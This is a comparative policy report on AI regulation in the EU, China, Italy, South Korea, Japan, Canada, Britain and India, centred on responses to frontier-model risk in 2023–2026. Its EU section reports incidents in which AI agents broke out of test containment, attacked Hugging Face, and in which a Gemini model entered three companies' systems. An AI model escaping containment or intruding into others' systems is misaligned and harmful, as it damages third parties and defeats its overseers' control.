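The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. He described the office's supervision until then as very cooperative. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about twenty had received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their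 training content and had stayed out of informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

In October the AI Office requested information about the summer's break-ins. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient. A panel of independent scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, helped to write the questions. These covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the company had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No American law gave officials a comparable right to request information.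 As of October, the Commission had neither established a breach of the law nor imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The Commission may not be able to go much further, because the break-ins happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official argued the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Benifei and his three colleagues disagree and say the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected.

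The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this gives the Commission only a weak argument. The Act defines such testing as deliberate testing of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission has a better argument where the model involved was already on sale, since the developer's duties then continue for as long as the model is in use. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This suggests the company took seriously the possibility that the Act applied, though it may only have been cautious. A court may have to decide. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a similar incident at Google, which disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered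 the systems of three companies during a test.

The AI Office employs around 125 people, which Benifei considers far too few. It also depends on access to foreign models. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export control orders, and an EU official, speaking anonymously, admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express. The White House Accord left open how qualified and independent an outside evaluator must be. The office has begun work on this question by holding a workshop, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

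### How EU leaders answered the calls for pacing

The Commission first responded to Amodei's September essay by pointing to its own law. On 14 September, Regnier said that the EU welcomed new models as long as they complied with the Act, and that companies had to prove their services were safe, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. He took no position on whether development should slow down.

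Virkkunen did so the next day. She thought a global agreement to slow down was unrealistic, because somebody would always want to go faster (Infobae, *Bruselas no ve realista un acuerdo global para ralentizar el desarrollo*, 2026). She preferred international safety standards, particularly for cybersecurity, and said that AI, like nuclear energy, needs limits on its uses (ABC Color, *Vicepresidenta de la CE no ve realista un acuerdo global*, 2026).

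In her annual address to Parliament on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen said that the heads of the most advanced companies were calling for a slowdown on self-improving models, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She promised to invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts "to pace the frontier", and to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing and verification, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

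Von der Leyen's speech does not quite contradict Virkkunen, who had ruled out a worldwide agreement but not a voluntary effort by a few companies. It was much more favorable than Trump's response three days earlier, but she proposed no limit on training and no change to the Act. Supporting a slowdown was also easy for her, since nearly all the companies that would have to slow down are American. She also said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, called this a major shift from the year before.

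In October Virkkunen suggested that some warnings about human extinction might be marketing. She added that a company that believed its system was very dangerous should not put it on the market, cash.ch reports. David Sacks had said much the same in Washington, but he was defending having no law, whereas Virkkunen can ask the Commission to withdraw a model. At an industry summit in Dublin on 14 October, she complained that companies were spending too little time on testing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used the summit to call for new safety laws and mandatory incident reports, while OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, asked for a "balance" between safety and innovation, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*.

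National leaders were more worried about falling behind. They held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November and heard from Geoffrey Hinton and Mistral's Mensch. cash.ch's *Von der Leyen* reports that they discussed safety but talked mainly about how to keep up with the United States and China. President Emmanuel Macron wrote afterwards that Europe had no time to lose.

Von der Leyen's emphasis had changed too by 30 November, the day Amodei published his outline of a federal law. Europe "may be behind in building the frontier models", she told reporters in Brussels, and "we need to speed up here". She warned that if Europe relied on foreign AI, others would decide what it could use (Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). The Commission is planning seven "gigafactories", large computing centres where European companies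 could train advanced models, and is raising about €30 billion for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. If the plan succeeds, more European models will pass the 10^25 threshold, and governments that have so far regulated mostly American developers will have to decide how strictly to treat their own. The leaders are due to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

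## How China issued generative AI rules within months

China had binding rules on services like ChatGPT in force eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The heads of seven government bodies signed the final text on 10 July, according to the copy in Sidley's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, before the European Parliament and the Council had agreed on the AI Act.

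The Measures deal with what chatbots and image generators produce for the Chinese public. They contain no compute threshold and do not mention loss of control or a pause.

### What the Interim Measures require

The first duty concerns content. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers and users must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. They may not generate material that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene or false. The Measures treat a provider as a producer of online content, so it cannot shift all responsibility to the user. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop and remove it, correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

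Providers must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. But Zhang (2024) points out in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Measures never define what counts as infringement, which leaves courts to decide whether a developer may train on copyrighted work. For labels on images and video, the Measures refer to an earlier regulation, which requires a digital watermark on all generated content and a conspicuous label where it might mislead people.

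A provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the CAC if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning that many people could use it to form opinions or organise. A technical standard of February 2024 set out the tests for the assessment. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail.

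In practice, filing works as an approval process. Sun and Zeng report in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that eleven companies had filed and "received approval" to open their services to the public by 4 September 2023. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

The Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Sun and Zeng report that an expert opinion published on the CAC's social media account extended the exemption to businesses that supply generative AI to one another. A developer could therefore train a model, however powerful, without any duty under the Measures until it offered the model to the mainland public. This means the Measures don't cover internal testing, the stage at which the 2026 break-ins happened.

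### The April draft and the July text compared

The April draft was much stricter (English version by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, *Translation: Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI for the public, with no stated exemptions (Art. 2) | Exempts development and use that do not serve the public (Art. 2) |
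| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Provider must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | "Effective measures" to increase them (Art. 7) |
| Security assessment and filing | All services to the public (Art. 6) | Only services that could shape opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
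| Users' identity | Real names required (Art. 9) | No such rule; a service agreement instead (Art. 9) |
| Profiling of users | Banned (Art. 11) | Ban removed (Art. 11) |
| Overuse and addiction | Precautions for all users (Art. 10) | Precautions for minors (Art. 10) |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Stop, remove, correct and report; no deadline for retraining (Art. 14) |
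| Misuse by customers | Suspend or end service, even for breaches of business ethics (Art. 19) | Warn, restrict or suspend, for illegal acts only (Art. 14) |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Suspension or termination; fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings, correction orders, suspension; no fines (Art. 21) |
| Foreign services | No separate rule | CAC can have them blocked (Art. 20) |

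The changes to the accuracy rules mattered most. Language models sometimes produce false answers, and no developer knows how to prevent this completely. Every false answer could have put a provider in breach of the draft, whereas the final text requires only a serious effort at accuracy. Companies also avoided having to retrain a large model within three months each time a violation was found, which could have been very expensive.

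Dropping the fines mattered less, because the largest was only about $14,500. Under Article 21, officials still turn first to the penalties in other laws. Those in the Personal Information Protection Law go up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover.

A few duties became stricter than in the draft. Providers must now report illegal content to the authorities. During an inspection, they must provide technical and data support and explain their training data and how their algorithms work, whereas the draft asked only for descriptions.

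### Who won the changes

The government did not publish the comments it received, so the evidence of who influenced the text comes mainly from comparing the text with public statements. Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to feedback from AI companies (including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime), legal experts, and research institutes attached to government bodies such as the industry ministry. The law firm Han Kun (2023) also considered the text "substantially revised" after public feedback and more tolerant of immature services.

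Academics can be linked most clearly to a specific change. Sun and Zeng report in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the security assessment to services that could sway opinion or mobilise people, and Article 17 contains that limit. Companies and practising lawyers had argued that nobody could guarantee that training data taken from the open internet was true. The new wording on data meets that objection, but it also suited ministries that wanted the industry to grow.

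The CAC had issued the draft alone. Six more bodies signed the final version, including the state planning commission and the ministries for industry and for science, whose task is to promote AI. The final version also added articles on shared computing power, public training data and "tolerant and cautious" supervision. Zhang reads the final version as a compromise reached after hard bargaining, in which officials who favoured development had gained more influence than those who wanted tight control. She quotes a Chinese legal scholar who called the failure to develop AI the biggest threat to national security.

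The economy strengthened their case. A crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value. Youth unemployment passed 20% in June 2023, and investors were wary of any sign that AI would be the next target. American controls on chip exports gave Beijing another reason to avoid burdening its own developers. Zhang adds that the Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has much to lose from strict rules.

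### Why China could act so quickly

The CAC was already regulating generative AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Five days earlier, on 25 November 2022, it and two ministries had signed a regulation on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video. That regulation built on one signed in December 2021 for algorithms that recommend news, videos and products. The two regulations created most of the tools in the Interim Measures, including the watermark, the security self-assessment and the registry where companies file their algorithms.

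*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows both regulations back to 2017. The first grew out of the party's alarm at Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm instead of editors to choose stories. In 2020, a magazine article about apps that set dangerously short delivery times for riders caused a public outcry, which led to protections for workers. The second regulation began with face-swapping videos. Companies lobbied officials and persuaded them to say "deep synthesis" because it sounded less sinister than "deepfakes". Regulators had therefore spent five years arguing about definitions and methods before they began the 2023 draft.

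Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* explains that Chinese regulators still needed new rules because people had associated deep synthesis with making images and avatars, and ChatGPT proved useful for much more. But they could adapt existing rules to write the new ones.

The procedure was also short because the Measures are a departmental rule, which ministries can issue under existing laws with their heads' signatures and without a vote by the National People's Congress. Zhang notes that American and European regulators move more slowly because legislatures and courts constrain them. However, a ministry can attach only small fines to a departmental rule and cannot use it to create duties that have no basis in law.

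Zhang identifies fear of losing control over public discussion as the main reason the Chinese government acted early on AI. A chatbot that generates its own descriptions of Chinese politics for millions of people threatens a censorship system built on more than 30 sets of rules. By February 2023, before any draft of the generative AI rules existed, officials had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT through their platforms.

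The 2023 Measures were also unusually fast by Chinese standards.

| Regulation | Draft published | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 6 months |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 11½ months |
| Generative AI services | 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
| Labelling of AI content | 14 September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 11½ months |
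| Human-like AI services | 27 December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 6½ months |

All five used the same procedure, so procedure alone cannot explain the four months. In 2023, Chinese companies were waiting to launch their own chatbots but could not safely do so until they knew the rules. This gave the ministries responsible for economic growth a reason to hurry as well.

### How strict the rules are in practice

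Sheehan and Zhang disagree about how much these regulations constrain companies. Sheehan describes them as detailed and binding, and says their registry has become central to Chinese AI policy. In an earlier paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), he warned that chatbots might be unable to meet the draft's requirement for truth and accuracy. He published it on 10 July, the same day the ministers signed a text without that requirement.

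Zhang argues that the Measures mostly repeat existing law and offer the public little protection. She sees them mainly as a signal. Chinese agencies and courts have wide discretion and look to the leadership for guidance on how to use it, so a lenient text encourages them to treat AI companies lightly. It also reassures investors that the crackdown is over. She expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage but sees a risk that regulators will fall behind and fail to prevent an accident.

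Sheehan and Zhang disagree partly because Sheehan mainly traces how officials wrote the rules of 2021 and 2022, while Zhang predicts how they will apply the rules of 2023. Neither bases the argument on a count of penalties. Known cases suggest that enforcement depends on the issue. Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store around the time the Measures took effect, and Zhang calls the security assessment a licence and cites lawyers who found it unusually demanding. Both the removals and the assessment concern political content. Zhang's argument is stronger for copyright, privacy and discrimination, where the duties are vague and the state has less reason to enforce them.

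### Rules since 2023

Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated.

The rules on human-like services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a person's character and form emotional bonds with users. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over when a user talked about suicide. The *South China Morning Post* reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba were about to disable custom human-like agents because of the new rules.

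China has no binding rules aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. The CAC has instead issued guidance through a safety governance framework, first published in 2024. A new version in September 2026 included advice that developers and officials should watch for AI progress that goes beyond human expectations and control, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but does not specify what developers must test.

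A general AI law could fill this gap, but China has been slow to pass one. The government announced plans for the law in June 2023, and observers expected a draft in late 2024, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a model law that, Sun and Zeng note, was not limited to services for the public. The government left the law out of its 2025 legislative plan. In May 2026 Beijing said it was again speeding up work on the law, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports, but there was still no law in early December. A law needs a vote in the legislature and the agreement of many more ministries than a departmental rule does, so China loses most of its speed advantage.

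### The Western letters and the Chinese debate

The pause letter probably made no difference to the Measures. Officials had begun restricting ChatGPT weeks before the letter, and anything in the draft that the letter had asked for was already in earlier Chinese rules. The letter could have influenced the draft, since it reached the press thirteen days before the CAC published it. Sheehan shows that Chinese officials, scholars and journalists follow foreign debates closely and had earlier studied New York City's rules on algorithms. Sun and Zeng find that the drafters were responding partly to incidents abroad, including a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The extinction statement came out a week after the CAC had approved the final text internally on 23 May.

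Some Chinese scientists shared the letters' concerns. Yi Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the extinction statement. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That May, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the policy scholar Xue Lan co-wrote a paper in *Science* with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, urging governments to be ready to halt development if a model showed worrying capabilities.

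Chinese officials have endorsed human control over AI without accepting a slowdown. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang argued for regulation that allows fast progress, comparing safety to a car's brakes, which a driver must be able to trust before accelerating. The heads of Chinese AI companies have not generally asked for a slowdown either, according to Mint, so Beijing, unlike Washington, has not faced such appeals from its own industry.

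Beijing responded to Amodei's September 2026 essay within two days, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The reporter had asked about both a slowdown and claims that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world, and Guo did not address the slowdown separately. Amodei had linked the two subjects himself. His plan relied on export controls to protect the American lead, so a Chinese official who supported it would have been supporting those controls. Amodei also wanted Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

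The state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan a "silent AI Cold War", but also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Unlike Trump, the newspaper thus treated the danger as real. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay the same weekend describing six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. Chen also wrote that some countries used talk of national security to deny others advanced technology, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian news site relaying *The Washington Post*. His essay appeared in a journal run by the CAC and had probably gone to press before Amodei's essay came out, so it is better evidence of settled policy than of a reply to Amodei.

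After the essays of 30 November, the first reported Chinese replies came from advisers at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount," according to Free Press Journal. Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked AI strategy institute, said evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

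Both men were closer to Amodei on regulation than on speed. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong called for mandatory incident reports and, like Amodei in June, took civil aviation as his model, since strict safety rules there have not stopped innovation. He also wanted to put into practice the incident-reporting channel that China and the United States announced in September. Xue Lan, who chaired the session, warned that developers may not know beforehand when a model will cross the limits they set for it, which complicates Gao's approach.

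## Why some jurisdictions moved quickly and others did not

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gives a common starting date for comparing governments. Italy restricted the service 120 days later. China's Interim Measures took effect 258 days after the release and 126 days after their first draft. By 4 December 2026, 1,465 days after the release, the US Congress and the British and Canadian parliaments had not passed a law on frontier models.

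| Jurisdiction and measure | First draft | Adopted | In force | Days after ChatGPT | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: order against ChatGPT | None | 30 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 120 | One company's use of personal data |
| China: Interim Measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 258 | Content, data and registration of public services |
| United States: Take It Down Act | June 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 19 May 2025 (criminal ban) | 901 | Intimate images, including AI-generated ones |
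| Japan: AI Promotion Act | 28 February 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 4 June 2025 | 917 | Promotion of AI; no penalties |
| EU: AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 976 | Documents and copyright; systemic risk for the largest models |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 2021 | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 1,149 | Labels, high-impact uses, safety of the largest models |
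| India: labelling rules | 22 October 2025 | 10 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 1,178 | Labels on AI content and faster removal |
| Canada: Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | 16 June 2022 | Died 6 January 2025 | – | – | High-impact systems; general-purpose systems in later amendments |
| Britain: frontier AI bill | None published | – | – | – | Developers of the most powerful models |
| United States: FRONTIER Act | 4 June 2026 | – | – | – | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |

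Japan's law took 96 days to go from draft to entry into force and India's rules took 121, both less time than China's. China still finished earlier, mainly because it published its draft 132 days after ChatGPT's release, compared with 821 days for Japan and 1,057 for India. The EU published its proposal 588 days before ChatGPT's release, but Parliament did not vote for duties on the models themselves until June 2023, and those duties began to apply 780 days after that vote.

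### Content and data first, catastrophe later

The table mixes rules on what AI systems produce or the data they use with rules on catastrophic risk. A country can adopt one kind early without having any of the other.

| Jurisdiction | Binding rules on generated content or personal data | Binding rules on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| China | Deep synthesis rules, January 2023; Interim Measures, August 2023 | None |
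| EU, including Italy | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since 2018 | AI Act, August 2025 |
| South Korea | Bans on election deepfakes and on viewing sexual deepfakes, 2024 | AI Basic Act, January 2026 |
| Britain | Ban on sharing intimate deepfakes, January 2024 | None |
| United States | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | None at federal level; California from January 2026 |
| India | Labelling rules, February 2026 | None |
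| Japan | General privacy law | None; outline of a bill, November 2026 |
| Canada | General privacy law | None |

China's deep synthesis rules came into force 41 days after ChatGPT's release, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, had applied for more than four years by then. No jurisdiction had binding rules on catastrophic risk from AI until August 2025, 976 days after the release.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

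Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted under the GDPR. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante opened its inquiry after press reports of the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the bug, the Garante's president signed an urgent order on his own authority, and the board ratified it on 8 April (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023).

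The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes the order as a temporary limitation, but OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about individuals and did not check users' ages.

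The pause letter had reached the press the day before. ISACA's *AI Systems Training Pause Sought* finds no basis for linking the letter to the order, and the fact that the inquiry began with the bug supports that view. None of the order's terms concerned how powerful a model was.

The Garante met OpenAI on 5 April and on 11 April set the conditions listed in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). By 30 April OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of data and show it to Italians before they signed up. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely instead on users' consent or on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that lets people object. It had to let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, ask it to correct or delete false statements about them. It also had to ask users' ages at once, install proper age checks by 30 September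 and run a publicity campaign. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that the service was back on 28 April, which was 29 days after the order.

The Garante took much longer to punish OpenAI, fining it €15 million in November 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. It held that the case had fallen under Ireland's jurisdiction since February 2024, when Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules.

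Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations in 2023, but only Italy's reached a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. It argues that Italy's temporary order nonetheless changed the product within weeks. In June 2024, Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta on privacy grounds to put off training its models on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year.

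The Garante used the same powers in early 2025 to impose a ban on the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which had gained millions of downloads within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). The ban was still in place in March 2026.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korean lawmakers were working on an AI law before ChatGPT's release. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"* dates the discussions to 2021, while its *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* dates the bill to December 2022. The dates probably differ because lawmakers merged several bills. A committee passed the merged text on 14 February 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation for Trustworthy AI*. This was 76 days after ChatGPT's release and eight weeks before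 China published its draft generative AI rules.

The bill would have let companies develop AI without prior approval, a principle supporters called "permit first, regulate later". This became the main dispute, and lawmakers could not agree on it even though ChatGPT had raised interest in the subject (Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'*). The bill died when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Growing concern about generative AI then moved lawmakers away from the principle, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*. Members of several parties introduced six new bills by August, and the Assembly passed a combined version on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it impeached the president (Foley & Lardner's *South Korea National Assembly Passes New AI Bill*).

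The Act took effect 13 months later. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes three sets of duties. Companies must label realistic AI-generated images, video and sound. Operators of "high-impact" systems, which make automated decisions in fields such as energy, transport and finance, must allow for human supervision and explain the results. Developers of "high-performance" AI must manage safety risks. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the compute threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

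Korean officials presented the safety duties as the first in the world, although the EU's had applied since August 2025. When the Act took effect, the science ministry believed that no existing model, domestic or foreign, met its criteria for high-performance AI. The ministry will not investigate or fine anyone for at least the first year. After that, it can fine a company only for ignoring an order to correct a violation, up to a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,300). California can fine a company roughly fifty times as much under SB 53.

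Even so, Korean companies found the law burdensome. In a survey of 101 AI startups, 98% said they were not ready to comply (Lee, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, 2026). One lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until 2029. Civil society groups complained that it does little for people harmed by others' use of AI. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that industry was still unsure what "high-impact" meant in July, when the first amendments took effect. Those amendments dealt with government purchases of AI and help for people who struggle to use it.

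Lawmakers then introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One bill, from the opposition lawmaker Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. Its sponsors argue that the Act, which had been in force for about half a year, has no adequate system for such models.

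### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act contains almost nothing a company could violate. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains that few Japanese people and companies were using or investing in AI, and that the government deliberately left out penalties because it wanted to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country". The Act sets up a government headquarters for AI strategy and requires a national plan. Officials can investigate harm and advise companies, but companies don't have to respond. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence* records that the cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February 2025 and the upper house adopted it on 28 May. The ruling coalition had lost its majority in the lower house the previous autumn, but the bill imposed so few duties that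 opponents had little to object to.

Some companies then refused to answer. On 27 November 2026 a Japanese government panel published an outline of a tougher law, which Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) describes. The law would cover high-performance services, including foreign ones, with enough users in Japan to pose a risk. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and report serious harm or a concrete risk of it. The government would first recommend a correction, then order it, and could punish a company only for defying the order or a demand for information. The newspaper *Nikkei* reported fines of up to 100 million yen, or about $627,000, though the outline gives no figure.

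Before publishing the outline, officials heard from the Japanese subsidiaries of OpenAI and Anthropic at a closed meeting, according to SBS's *일본, AI 안전 의무 법제화 추진…위반 시 벌칙 신설*. The government plans to hold a public consultation and send the bill to parliament in 2027.

### Canada, Britain and India

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act on 16 June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The act was the third part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact systems", with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. But it left ministers to define "high-impact" later, and critics objected that Parliament was being asked to approve a law without knowing whom it covered.

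In September 2023 Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, published a voluntary code for generative AI. Two months later he proposed amendments to Bill C-27 that named seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The committee studying the bill spent most of 2024 on its privacy part. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued (suspended until a new session). This ended every unfinished government bill, including C-27, which had been introduced 935 days earlier. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he would not reintroduce the AI part unchanged, and he put the adoption of AI ahead of regulation.

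Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won the election with a majority of more than 170 seats. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make the AI Safety Institute independent.

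The bill never appeared. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, after the House of Lords had repeatedly tried to add protection for artists to a different law. This delayed the rules on frontier models, which few in Parliament opposed, until ministers could settle the much more bitter dispute over copyright.

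India's government told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law to regulate AI. It nearly changed course in early 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March the IT ministry advised companies to get government permission before offering "under-tested" models to Indian users. Startup founders protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. Its *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 concluded that existing laws could deal with most AI risks, and listed "innovation over restraint" among seven principles. Binding labelling rules took effect the following February, but the ministry made them under an existing law from 2000. The rules also cut the time platforms have to obey an official removal order from 36 hours to three.

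### How researchers compare AI laws

Most comparative research classifies AI laws without measuring how long they took to pass. In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford distinguishes a market-led American model, a state-led Chinese one and a rights-based European one. Mulrenan (2026), in *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, draws a similar contrast between light American rules, the EU's risk tiers and China's long series of policy documents. These categories describe the content of laws better than their timing, and they do not explain why Britain and Canada, which have similar parliaments, failed to pass a law for different reasons.

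The 2024 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index* searched the laws of 128 countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 148 laws containing it, passed in 32 countries between 2016 and 2023. This method gives a law that funds AI courses the same weight as one that restricts frontier models.

Nine jurisdictions are too few to show statistically which factors made some move faster than others. Comparing measures within one country is more informative because its institutions and companies stay roughly the same.

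### Existing powers and existing drafts

An official who already has the legal power to act can respond within weeks. This explains Italy's order and much of China's speed, since the CAC could adapt its deep synthesis rules. It also fits India's labelling rules.

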